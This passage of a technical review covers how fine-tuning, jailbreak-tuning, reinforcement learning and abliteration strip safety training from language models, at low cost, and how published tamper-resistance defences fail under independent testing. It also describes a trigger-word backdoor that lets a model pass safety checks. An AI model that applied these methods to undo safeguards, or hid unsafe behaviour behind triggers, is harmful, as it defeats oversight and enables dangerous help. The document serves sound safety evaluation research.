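These studies also count successes in a way that fits real use fairly well. Paulus and colleagues let their attacker write ten prompts per request and counted a success if any of them worked. By this measure, the attacker succeeded on 56% of requests against the original Qwen model. Someone who types prompts can see which attempts fail, unlike an offline attacker on a watermark, so they can try up to ten times and stop when one works.

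Training the attacker model is harder to do unnoticed. Padmakumar and colleagues' model wrote about 180,000 prompts in each pass through its training data. A commercial provider could well notice that many harmful requests from one account and block it, but no provider can block someone who trains against an open-weight model on their own machine. The more realistic threat to a commercial model is therefore an attacker model trained against open models and then used sparingly, so success on unseen targets matters more than success on the training target.

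A trained prompt writer can't show that the model it tests lacks dangerous knowledge. If every prompt fails, that model may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and reliably refuse to reveal it. Reliable refusal may be enough for a commercial model that users can only prompt, but it isn't enough for a model that anyone can download, because an attacker with the weights doesn't need to find a prompt that works.

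## Fine-tuning a model against its own safety training

Someone with a model's weights or access to a service for fine-tuning it can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests paired with compliant answers, which cost less than $0.20. The model then gave fully harmful answers to 88.8% of test requests, up from 1.8% before fine-tuning.

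*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023), from the same month, describes similar fine-tuning of the largest Llama 2 chat model, which took one GPU and cost less than $200. The original model refused 95% of 783 harmful requests, and the tuned copy refused 0.6%. The copy also stopped refusing most requests that involved copyright, a subject its fine-tuning data didn't cover. It scored 63% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 62% before fine-tuning.

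### Why the refusals go and the skills stay

The leading explanation is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this shallow safety alignment. The probability of a harmful answer to a request x is a product:

P(harmful answer | x) = P(compliant opening | x) × P(harmful rest | x, compliant opening)

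Suppose that before safety training, a model starts to comply with 70% of harmful requests, and 90% of those responses end in a harmful answer. It then gives harmful answers to 63% of the requests. If safety training cuts the first number to 0.1% and leaves the second unchanged, the overall rate falls to 0.09% and the model looks very safe. But anyone who gets the model to start complying again will get the harmful answers back.

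Fine-tuning is well suited to restoring the compliant openings that safety training made unlikely. Supervised fine-tuning minimises −log p for each token of the example answers, so the gradient on that token's score has size 1 − p. This is 0.999 for an opening token with a probability of 0.1%, but only 0.1 for a later token already at 90%. Training on compliant answers therefore mostly changes the opening. The tokens that depend on the model's skills tend to have high probabilities already, which is probably why those skills survive.

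Qi and Panda's team observed this pattern when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples. The first few tokens had by far the largest errors and gradients, and their probabilities changed the most. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

Two further tests involved no training. The base version of the same model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When the researchers made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. They also tried the reverse, starting the chat model's answer with the first tokens of a harmful one. Five such tokens raised the rate of harmful answers from near zero to 42.1%, and 40 tokens raised it to 57.0%. Even with 40 tokens, the model still avoided a harmful answer 43% of the time, so the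 explanation is only partial, and some of the safety training must affect more than the opening of an answer.

The best evidence comes from an experiment that limited how much fine-tuning could change the first few tokens of a response. The researchers modified the training objective so that the gradient for a token shrinks as its probability moves away from the original model's. Once training has raised a token's probability by a factor of about 2.7, the gradient falls to 24% of normal for tokens two to five, but only to 95% for later tokens. After ordinary fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, the model gave harmful answers 88.9% of the time, compared with 4.6% under the modified objective.

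This is good evidence that the opening of a response matters. But a model that has to begin with a refusal will go on refusing, so the test doesn't show whether the later tokens stayed safe. Someone who can write the opening themselves could presumably still get the rest of a harmful response, and an attacker with the weights would use the ordinary fine-tuning objective.

### What the first tokens leave unexplained

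To make safety training less shallow, Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. After this, starting the model's answer with 40 harmful tokens produced a harmful answer only 4.5% of the time. Fine-tuning on harmful data still broke the model's refusals, though less badly in several cases. The 1 − p argument suggests this is because fine-tuning pushes hard on any token that safety training has made improbable, wherever it appears in the answer. Deeper training would then give an attacker more tokens to change without making any of them harder to change.

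Safety training can also be made less shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. Average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with a staged version.

It is harder to explain why harmless training data weakens refusals, since nothing in it rewards a harmful answer. The 2023 study had raised forgetting as a possible explanation but not tested it. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) did so in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, using eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They fitted a probe, a simple classifier of a model's internal activations, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied it unchanged to 138 copies fine-tuned on harmless data. In 84 of these copies, compliance with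 harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points.

At the last token of the request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before in all 138 copies. But at the last token before the answer, where the model computes how to begin, the copies with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% for the rest. The requests that a copy complied with had moved furthest towards the harmless side. The copies evidently still contain the information that a request is harmful, which counts against forgetting as the explanation for their weakened refusals.

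These results fit the shallow explanation well, but Cao and colleagues don't know why harmless data changes the activations just before the answer, or whether this change causes the compliance or only accompanies it. A probe shows what information the activations hold, which may differ from what the model uses. The information also isn't always fully intact. On requests from other datasets, the copies with weakened refusals kept only 84% of the separation at the end of the request.

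*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupted harmful answers with the tokens that normally open a model's turn and read the activations there. The later the tokens appeared in the answer, the more clearly the activations marked the content as harmful. If safety training affected only the first few tokens of an answer, one might expect that signal to fade.

### Four kinds of training data

Experiments in this area use four main kinds of data, which test different things:

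| Training data | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests with compliant answers | Whether refusals survive a direct attack by someone who controls the training |
| Ordinary harmless data | Whether refusals survive customisation by a user with no bad intent |
| Ordinary data with a small harmful share | How much harmful material it takes, and whether dilution protects the model |
| Harmful requests phrased as a known jailbreak | Whether training can make a weak jailbreak reliable |

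Fine-tuning on a few openly harmful examples can still undo a model's safety training. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), ten such examples raised attack success above 70% on three safety tests for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and the safety training of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model failed in the same way.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers. In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) used it on 15 models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, including reasoning models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They scored each attack by multiplying its success rate by the share of general ability that the model kept. The average score was 81% with a set of harmful prompts, 79% with a single prompt, and 69% for abliteration, an older method that edits out an internal direction linked to refusal. A model can't learn about dozens of kinds of harm from one prompt, so training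 must have weakened something that refusals have in common.

With harmless data, the damage depends on the type of task. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that one pass through Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8% and those of a Llama 2 model from 0.3% to 16.1%. Cao and colleagues repeated the exercise on newer models, with three LoRA runs on each of seven models for every dataset:

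| Harmless dataset | Runs that weakened refusals | Median rise in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 21 of 21 | 22 points |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 18 of 21 | 22 points |
| Code-Alpaca (coding instructions) | 15 of 21 | 15 points |
| School maths and medical exam questions | 3 of 42 | Mostly within a few points of zero |

All three exceptions in the last row come from one model, OLMo 2, after training on maths. Perhaps the instruction sets do more damage because they train a model to answer all sorts of requests directly, and complying with a harmful request also means answering it directly. Cao and colleagues review earlier studies that link the damage to harmless examples that resemble harmful ones and to unusual examples. None of this explains why training on maths affects OLMo 2 but not the other models.

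Diluting harmful training data with harmless examples offers some protection, but less for some models than for others. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) compared a small harmful share with purely harmful data on two Google models. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, purely harmful data raised the harmfulness score by about 50 points more than the small share did, on a 100-point scale. For the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash, the difference was only 10 to 20 points, because the small share had already caused most of the increase. The paper also tested two open-weight models with 8 billion parameters, reducing the harmful share from 2% to 0.2%, or ten examples in 5,000. Even ten examples could remove nearly all refusals, given some kinds of data and enough training.

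### Jailbreak-tuning on commercial models

Murphy and colleagues mainly studied whether the wording of the harmful examples matters. In jailbreak-tuning, the attacker adds the wording of a known jailbreak to the harmful requests in the training data, then uses the same wording in requests to the fine-tuned model. The team tested the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then offered for fine-tuning: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash, and Claude 3 Haiku. They also ran a few tests on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

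Each main run used 100 harmful examples. The results are StrongREJECT scores for 60 harmful requests, where 1 is the most harmful:

| Wording added to the harmful examples | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Partial loss of refusals, with large differences between models; about 0.35 for GPT-4o |
| A harmless instruction about style | Often more harmful than no added wording; 0.7 or more for GPT-4o |
| A format or language that safety training covered poorly | Less useful answers |
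| An appeal to be helpful and not refuse | Close to the maximum on nearly every model |

The attack needs both the training and the jailbreak wording. The same jailbreaks had little effect on models without the training, and only part of the full effect on models trained on plain harmful examples. Several strong prompt attacks from other studies scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models, while the best kind of jailbreak-tuning reached 0.8 or more. Jailbreaks that worked better as plain prompts also tended to work better in training, but this correlation is uncertain because few of them worked well as prompts.

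The models mostly kept their general ability after fine-tuning. MMLU scores stayed about the same for three of the four OpenAI models, but GPT-4.1 mini lost some ability with every kind of fine-tuning. Some newer models seemed more vulnerable than older ones. The results also show that developers' screening of uploaded data is incomplete.

Murphy and colleagues conclude that releasing a fine-tunable model also releases its "evil twin", which is equally capable and will help with anything. The evidence that the twin will help with anything is strong, but the evidence that it is equally capable is weaker, because StrongREJECT doesn't check whether an answer is correct and MMLU doesn't test dangerous tasks. The twin is also limited to the original's knowledge, which matters when the original lacks dangerous knowledge.

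Nobody has explained why the added wording makes such a difference, as Murphy and colleagues acknowledge. A fixed phrase may give the model a consistent cue to comply, which may be easier to learn than complying with harmful requests in general. This would fit their finding that even meaningless trigger words sometimes made an attack more severe, although the triggers had no consistent effect on the two small open-weight models.

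Fine-tuning can also make a model unsafe mainly when a request contains a trigger, which is a problem for anyone checking the model. In 2023, Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a few trigger words. It gave harmful answers to 4.2% of test requests without the trigger and 63.3% with it, so the model might well have passed a safety check that didn't include the trigger.

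### How the wrong settings flatter a safeguard

An attack with badly chosen settings can fail for reasons unrelated to the safeguard. *Safe LoRA* (2024) attacked Llama 3 with the settings that had removed Llama 2's refusals and found that Llama 3 required a higher learning rate, which makes each training step larger. Yet Llama 3 was less safe than Llama 2 before the attack. A tester who kept Llama 2's settings would have wrongly concluded that Llama 3's safety training was harder to remove.

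Stopping fine-tuning early can mislead just as badly. The Llama 2 model gave harmful answers 22% of the time after the second step and 88% after the sixth. The number of examples also matters, up to a point. In the 2023 study, half of a Llama 2 model's answers were harmful after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, and about 80% were with 50 or 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo was already near its highest rate with ten.

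More training doesn't always make an attack stronger. In the 2023 study, extra passes through Alpaca didn't reliably make models more harmful, probably because overfitting also made their answers worse. In their search over settings, Hossain and colleagues therefore count only attacks that leave the model with most of its ability. Among these, jailbreak-tuning was typically the most severe.

Researchers disagree about whether LoRA or full fine-tuning does more damage. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on harmless instruction data raised a Llama 3.1 model's compliance with harmful requests to between 34% and 59% with LoRA, and to between 54% and 84% when they trained all the weights. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) reports that LoRA did more damage to models that take images as well as text when the training data contained some harmful examples. The gap nearly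 closed once the researchers removed those examples.

Both results could be right. LoRA may fit a few harmful examples faster, while full training on harmless data moves the model further from where it started. But Cao and colleagues used different learning rates for the two methods, and their adapters changed only some of the weight matrices, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. A full test of a safeguard includes both methods.

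The random seed also affects the result. When Cao and colleagues repeated a run with the same model, data and settings but a different seed, compliance typically differed by about five points, and in one case by 26. In four of 40 combinations of model and dataset, some seeds weakened refusals enough to meet the study's ten-point standard and others didn't, so a single run can make a safeguard look sound when another run would not.

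Training settings can also hide differences between attacks. In Murphy and colleagues' tests on open-weight models, jailbreak-tuning did clearly more damage than other kinds of harmful data only at intermediate amounts of training. With very little training, every kind did little damage, and with a lot, every kind did nearly as much as possible. An attacker with a small budget benefits most from choosing the data well, and a tester who tried only very little or very heavy training would miss this.

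The choice of safety test can change the conclusion even when the training is the same. After Russinovich and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b on a single prompt, its attack success rate was 94% on AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, but 46% on StrongREJECT. For the abliterated version of the same model, the rates were 98% and 18%. Counting only refusals would make the two versions look almost equally dangerous, but StrongREJECT also takes the quality of the answer into account, and the abliterated version scored far lower on it.

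### Cost and access

Removing refusals has stayed cheap, although the reported costs cover different things:

| Model | Reported cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | Under $0.20 | Harmful answers rose from 1.8% to 88.8% |
| Llama 2 chat, 70 billion parameters (2023) | Under $200, including the cost of generating data | Refusals fell from 95% to 0.6% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters (2024) | Under $2.50 and 45 minutes on one GPU | Safety training removed |
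| Commercial models in *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) | About $50 and 1.5 to 4 hours per run | Near-maximum harmfulness with the best wording |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | Under $500 and about 10 hours | Refusals fell from 100% to 5% |

The Llama 3 figures come from *Badllama 3* (2024), which reports that the compute needed for such attacks fell from hundreds of GPU hours in 2022 to minutes in 2024. It also notes that an attacker only has to do the fine-tuning once. The result is an adapter of less than 100 megabytes that anyone can add to their own copy of the model.

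The Kimi figures come from an April 2026 safety evaluation described in Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* The evaluators judged Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, similar to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 in capabilities that have both civilian and dangerous uses. The $500 covers only computing and assumes an expert attacker, so an amateur might need more. Still, that is trivial for any organised group, and it buys a far more capable model than the $200 did in 2023.

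Fine-tuning services are becoming a less important way to undo safety training, at least at OpenAI. Since May 2026 the company has refused new fine-tuning jobs from organisations that hadn't used the service before, and on 6 January 2027 it will stop accepting them from its remaining self-serve customers. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions shut down eight days later, along with any fine-tuned copies. The results for those four models will then apply only to models that nobody can use through OpenAI's standard service.

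A company can close a service or delete a dangerous copy it hosts, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. So for open-weight models, any protection against fine-tuning has to be in the weights before release.

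## Whether defences against harmful fine-tuning hold up

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to train a model before release so that later harmful fine-tuning fails. These defences usually do well in the papers that introduce them but much worse when other researchers attack them. The main reason is that each one protects against a limited range of attacks, and someone who has the weights can choose an attack outside that range.

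### How the defences work

One approach is to simulate attacks during training. The best-known example is TAR (tampering attack resistance), which *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced. Its main use was to keep a model from giving out knowledge about weapons. The developer starts by suppressing that knowledge with unlearning, then repeats three steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on harmful data, as an attacker would.
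2. Measure how harmful the copy has become.
3. Adjust the original so that the same attack would do less damage, and train it on ordinary text to keep it useful.

In the version that Kuo and colleagues describe, training minimises

E[harm(attack(θ))] + λ · retain(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, and E for the average over several kinds of attack. The retain term grows when the model gets worse at ordinary text or its activations drift from those of the original model, and λ sets how much the term counts.

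Other defences disrupt the internal activations that lead to harmful answers. Circuit breakers train the model so that harmful requests no longer produce those activations. RepNoise pushes the activations for harmful answers towards random noise. Contrastive representation learning (CRL) pulls the activations for different harmful requests close together, so the model can't tell them apart well enough to answer in detail.

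Booster and T-Vaccine try to make harmful updates less effective. Let L(θ) be the model's error in predicting harmful answers, which an attacker wants to lower. Booster simulates one training step of size α in the direction of the gradient g and penalises the resulting drop in L. For a small step, the drop is approximately

L(θ) − L(θ − αg/‖g‖) ≈ α‖g‖

The penalty makes the gradient small at the released weights, so harmful fine-tuning starts slowly, but it does not limit the gradient a few hundred steps later. T-Vaccine instead trains the model to refuse while adding limited disturbances to the activations in selected layers, so that the model still refuses when those activations shift slightly.

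Self-destruction defences allow harmful fine-tuning but are meant to make it ruin the model. SEAM, for example, trains the model so that the gradients for harmful and ordinary text point in opposite directions. Each step towards harmful answers should then make the model worse at everything else.

Each of these defences depends on an assumption about the attacker:

| Defence | Assumption about the attacker |
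|---|---|
| TAR | Uses an attack similar to the simulated ones in length, method and settings |
| Circuit breakers, CRL, RepNoise | Won't train long enough to rebuild the disrupted activations |
| Booster | Gives up if progress is slow near the released weights |
| T-Vaccine | Shifts the activations only by a limited amount |
| SEAM | Needs a generally capable model and can't undo the link between the gradients |

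Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defences, including most of these, and found that all of them build in protection against a limited attacker during training, but nothing enforces that protection after release.

### Early claims that didn't last

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that small changes to the tests could overturn early results suggesting that RepNoise and TAR were very durable. In those results, a model with RepNoise still refused over 90% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, and TAR's developers claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

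Shuffling the training data was enough to defeat the RepNoise defence in some runs. The original code always used the same order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues kept the model, code and data but ran the attack five times with different orders. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one.

Qi and colleagues tested the defence TAR with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. The original TAR paper had reported that two attacks failed completely and a third raised accuracy to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the model scored above 60% in the best run of each, close to its accuracy before TAR was applied.

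They also found that some attacks on TAR had failed because the gradients in the first few steps were so large that the updates damaged the model. When they raised the learning rate more gradually, the attack succeeded consistently. Athalye and colleagues had found much the same weakness in most of the image-classifier defences they examined.

Results also depended on the format of the test questions. An early TAR model scored about 25% on the biology questions in the standard format but more than 45% in a chat format, so it had kept much of the knowledge. A later version fixed this, but it often gave garbled answers to harmless biology questions and scored 5% on school maths problems, compared with 74% without TAR.

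The original TAR paper had disclosed some of these limits. It reported uneven resistance to LoRA-style fine-tuning and to some learning rates that the simulated attacks hadn't covered. Its attacks also ran for 500 steps by default, compared with 5,000 in the headline claim.

Defences across the field show the same gap between reported and independently tested resistance. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other researchers run the attacks, the best result is resistance to several hundred steps.

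Steps are also a poor unit of comparison, because the number of examples per step varies. In some of Qi and colleagues' tests, 1,000 steps covered 64,000 examples, counting repeats. Zloczower and colleagues' longest attack had 3,375 steps but covered only 27,000 examples.

In a later paper, *AntiDote*, Sanyal, Ray and Mandal train a second network to generate harmful LoRA adapters and train the model to stay safe when those adapters are added. They report better resistance than earlier defences across 52 attacks, with less than a 0.5% loss in general ability. However, many of those attacks are prompts rather than fine-tuning, and the simulated attacker makes only low-rank changes. Zloczower and colleagues include AntiDote in their survey but did not test it in their experiments.

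### TamperBench

*TamperBench*, by Hossain and colleagues, applies the same set of attacks to every model and searches for the best settings for each one. The main experiment covers 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five are versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that other researchers had defended and released.

There are nine attacks:

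- **Harmless data:** full fine-tuning and LoRA, to represent accidental tampering.
- **Harmful data:** full fine-tuning, LoRA, fine-tuning in French, and three kinds of jailbreak-tuning.
- **No change to the weights:** an attack that adjusts the numerical form of the prompt directly until the model complies.

For each model and fine-tuning attack, the search runs 40 trials with different learning rates, training lengths, prompt formats and other settings. The eight fine-tuning attacks require 6,720 trials in total. The search excludes the attack on the prompt's numerical form because each run takes seven to eight times as much compute.

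For the StrongREJECT score, a judge decides whether each answer is a refusal and grades how specific and how convincing it is, from 1 to 5. With the grades rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

(1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness)/2

After the malicious attacks, the undefended Llama 3 model refused 10% of requests and had average grades of 4.82 and 4.75. The rescaled grades average about 0.95, and multiplying by 0.9, the share of requests the model did not refuse, gives the reported score of 0.85.

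StrongREJECT doesn't check whether an answer is correct, so a badly damaged model can still get a high score. *TamperBench* therefore also tests each attacked model on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions. The benchmark reports the most harmful trial whose MMLU-Pro score fell by no more than 10% in relative terms.

Suppose a model scores 50% on MMLU-Pro before the attack, so an attacked copy must score at least 45%. Two invented trials show how the rule works:

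| Trial | StrongREJECT | MMLU-Pro | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 30% | No |
| B | 0.78 | 47% | Yes |

*TamperBench* would report 0.78. Trial A complies more, but its answers are probably less useful because the model has lost so much ability.

Qwen3-8B scored 59% on MMLU-Pro before the attacks. Under the limit on capability loss, an attacked copy must still score at least 53%. When Hossain and colleagues removed that limit and looked only for the highest StrongREJECT score, full fine-tuning produced a model that scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

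The rule has a weakness with defended models because it compares each model with its own score before the attack. If a defence has already reduced a model's score to 18%, an attacked copy needs to score only about 16% to count. The result may look like a successful attack on a capable model, although the defence had already destroyed much of the model's ability.

### What TamperBench found

For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74 within the limit. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. In smaller follow-up searches, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 0.88 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93, so larger models don't seem to be more resistant.

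Some small models looked more resistant mainly because they wrote worse answers. After malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen base model averaged 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter version averaged 0.84, but the two refused about equally often.

Of the five released defences, only TAR clearly reduced the damage from malicious attacks. It lowered the worst StrongREJECT score from 0.88 to about 0.76 and raised the average refusal rate after malicious attacks from 10% to 38%. But the TAR model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of this loss came from not giving answers in the requested format, but the score rose only to 24% when a language model judged the answers instead.

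CRL helped a little against accidental tampering, with an average score of 0.26 compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. Against malicious attacks, both averaged 0.85. This isn't surprising, because CRL's designers intended it mainly for attacks through prompts and internal activations. Hossain and colleagues still called it a leading defence, under the name Triplet, in their February 2026 abstract, but in the version published in August they conclude that current defences largely fail.

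Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models, using the settings from the original papers. With Booster, CRL and two others, the average stayed within 0.04 of the undefended average on two of the models. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the others. T-Vaccine reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 10%, and the attacks still made those models harmful.

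The original settings may have been wrong for these models, so Hossain and colleagues searched for better ones for Booster and a version of TAR. They tuned the defences against a weakened LoRA attack with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data, or roughly 20 harmful examples at the usual batch size. Under that attack, Qwen3-8B and a Llama base model both reached a StrongREJECT score of 0.56 without a defence. Booster cut this to 0.07 for Qwen3-8B but only to 0.41 for the Llama model. The TAR version lowered the score of another Llama model from 0.39 to 0.22.

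Every version of both defences still ended at 0.82 or higher against the full-strength LoRA attack. The defences could be useful to a company that runs a fine-tuning service and screens the data, because little harmful material would get through. An attacker who has downloaded the weights can train on as much harmful material as they like.

### What happens when the attacker keeps training

Zloczower and colleagues tested a simpler way around a defence, training for longer. They applied six defences to four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each defended model with LoRA on 9,000 harmful examples. Each run made three passes through the data at one of three learning rates, giving 72 runs. For comparison, they ran the same attack on undefended models.

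The StrongREJECT score rose in all 72 runs, by between 0.022 and 0.520 and by 0.372 on average. The smallest increase hardly shows that a defence failed, so it is more useful to compare defended models with undefended ones. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

These scores aren't comparable with those from *TamperBench*, because Zloczower and colleagues used different test requests and an automatic judge that tends to give lower scores.

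The results varied much more on other models, as these runs at the highest learning rate show:

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | General ability, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 45% to 54% |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 57% to 50% |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 46% to 26% |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | 43% to 38% |

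Vaccine, the predecessor of T-Vaccine, gave the attacker a model that was more harmful and more capable. CTRAP is a self-destruction defence designed to make the model collapse, but Zephyr lost only seven points of general ability. VAA trains refusals to survive small weight changes and emphasises the training examples that the model handles worst. On Qwen3, it left the attacker with a model that did about as well as guessing.

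VAA on Zephyr is the one clear exception, since harmfulness stayed low at every learning rate. But the defence greatly reduced general ability. The defended model started with a score of 43%, compared with 66% for the undefended one. Zloczower and colleagues also point out that even three passes are a limited budget, so a longer attack might still succeed. They used one seed per run. They also used the same capability questions to choose some of the defences' settings and to evaluate them, which probably makes those defences look slightly better than they are.

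### Preparing for longer attacks, and attacks without training

A natural response is to simulate longer attacks during training. TAR has to run a new simulated attack for every update to the defended model, so long attacks quickly become too expensive. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which runs one long attack, records the total change in the weights, δ, and reuses it for many updates. The defence minimises

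α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ)

where L is the model's error in giving safe answers and α sets the balance between staying safe after the attack and being safe at release. Reusing δ works only while the defended weights stay close to those from which the attack started, so PATCHER recomputes it regularly.

The table gives attack success on AdvBench after full fine-tuning of a defended Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. The columns differ in the attacker's training data:

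| Defence | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Toxic-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56% | 70% | 76% |
| Vaccine | 73% | 79% | 85% |
| Booster | 57% | 68% | 78% |
| TAR | 91% | 92% | 97% |
| PATCHER | 18% | 37% | 71% |

PATCHER is the best of these defences, but its advantage depends heavily on the attacker's data. The paper's abstract reports reductions of 53% to 68% compared with the next-best method, all from attacks using BeaverTails data. With Toxic-DPO, the reduction on AdvBench is only about 6%. An attacker can try all three datasets and use the one that works best.

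TAR did worse here than ordinary safety training. The comparison may be a little unfair, because TAR's developers had claimed only a marginal benefit for refusals and had focused on weapons knowledge.

An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. Kuo and colleagues broke TAR and SEAM with attacks that use no fine-tuning. They also compared five defences on a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. Harmful fine-tuning succeeded 77% of the time on the undefended model, 73% with SEAM, 57% with Vaccine and 50% with TAR. Abliteration, which needs no training, succeeded 98% of the time against SEAM and 83% against TAR.

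In these abliteration figures, a request counts as a success if any of up to 96 variants of the attack worked. This is a realistic measure because someone with the weights can try them all. In another of Kuo and colleagues' experiments, ten variants chosen using a separate set of requests achieved on average 85% of the success rate of the full set.

The results for TAR also depend on how the developer trains it. In a separate experiment with the same Llama model and test set, abliteration succeeded only 26% of the time against TAR. The TAR-trained model scored 47% on MMLU, compared with 68% for the undefended model, so resistance again came with a loss of general ability.

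Kuo and colleagues then trained models to withstand abliteration, again by simulating the attack. Combined with TAR, this lowered the success rate of fine-tuning to 43% and of abliteration to 67%. This is progress against known attacks, but both still succeed on a large share of requests.

### Worst case, average and area under the curve

A defence can look good or bad depending on how researchers summarise its results. *TamperBench* gives the worst StrongREJECT score across all attacks and the average across malicious ones. Suppose a defence lowers the score for six of the seven malicious attacks to 0.25 but leaves the seventh at 0.85. The average falls to 0.34, which looks like a major improvement, but the worst score is unchanged.

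If an attacker can try several methods and see which one works, a defence's worst-case result is a better guide to its strength than its average. The average is more useful for estimating how much searching the attacker has to do. It could also matter for someone who follows one recipe from the internet and gives up if it fails.

The average can also change a lot with the judge. When Hossain and colleagues replaced the usual judge with a smaller model trained for the task, the released TAR model averaged 0.41 and the undefended model 0.76. That gap is much larger than the one in the worst case under the usual judge, though some of it presumably reflects the poor quality of TAR's answers.

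Neither measure takes account of how long a defence lasts. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, measure safety and general ability every 100 steps during an attack of 500 steps and multiply the two at each point. Their summary measure, the tamper resistance integral, is the area under the resulting curve:

TRI = ∫ safety(t) × capability(t) dt

Multiplying a model's safety score by its usefulness score prevents a useless model from scoring high just for being safe. Suppose two models are attacked for 500 steps, and each has a product of 0.5 until its defences fail and 0.1 afterwards. One model's defences fail after 400 steps and the other's after 50. Both models score 0.1 at the end, but their averages over the whole attack are 0.42 and 0.14.

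Dahlgren and Muhamed ranked eleven models this way. An undefended Phi-3 model came first with 0.358, and TAR came last, with 0.145 in their table but 0.161 in their text. TAR's average safety score was very high at 0.917, but its average capability was only 0.144.

Even TAR's safety score of 0.917 is suspicious. Safety here means the share of wrong answers on the hazardous biology questions in WMDP, so guessing would score 0.75. TAR did much worse than guessing, probably because it often failed to give a valid answer.

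The area under the curve also depends on what a model knew before fine-tuning, not just on its resistance. A model that never knew much about hazardous biology gets a high safety score without any defence, which may be why Phi-3 came first. A version of Llama 3 with a defence called latent adversarial training scored 0.321, compared with 0.316 for an undefended Llama 3.1 model. This difference is weak evidence that the defence helped, because each test had 100 questions and the starting models were slightly different.

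The measure also doesn't show whether the model is ever both harmful and capable during the attack, which matters most to an attacker because one such version is enough. A plot of harmfulness and capability throughout the attack, like the ones Zloczower and colleagues provide, is more useful than any of these single numbers.

### Whether raising the cost is enough

Defenders can argue that a safeguard need not be permanent to be useful. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can only make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". Qi and colleagues compare this with how safes are rated. A safe rated TL-15 is certified to withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, which is useful to know even though the expert would eventually get in.

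This is a good argument, but it requires a rating that a buyer can trust. For a model, the natural measure is a cost ratio:

R = cost of the cheapest successful attack on the defended model / the same cost for the undefended model

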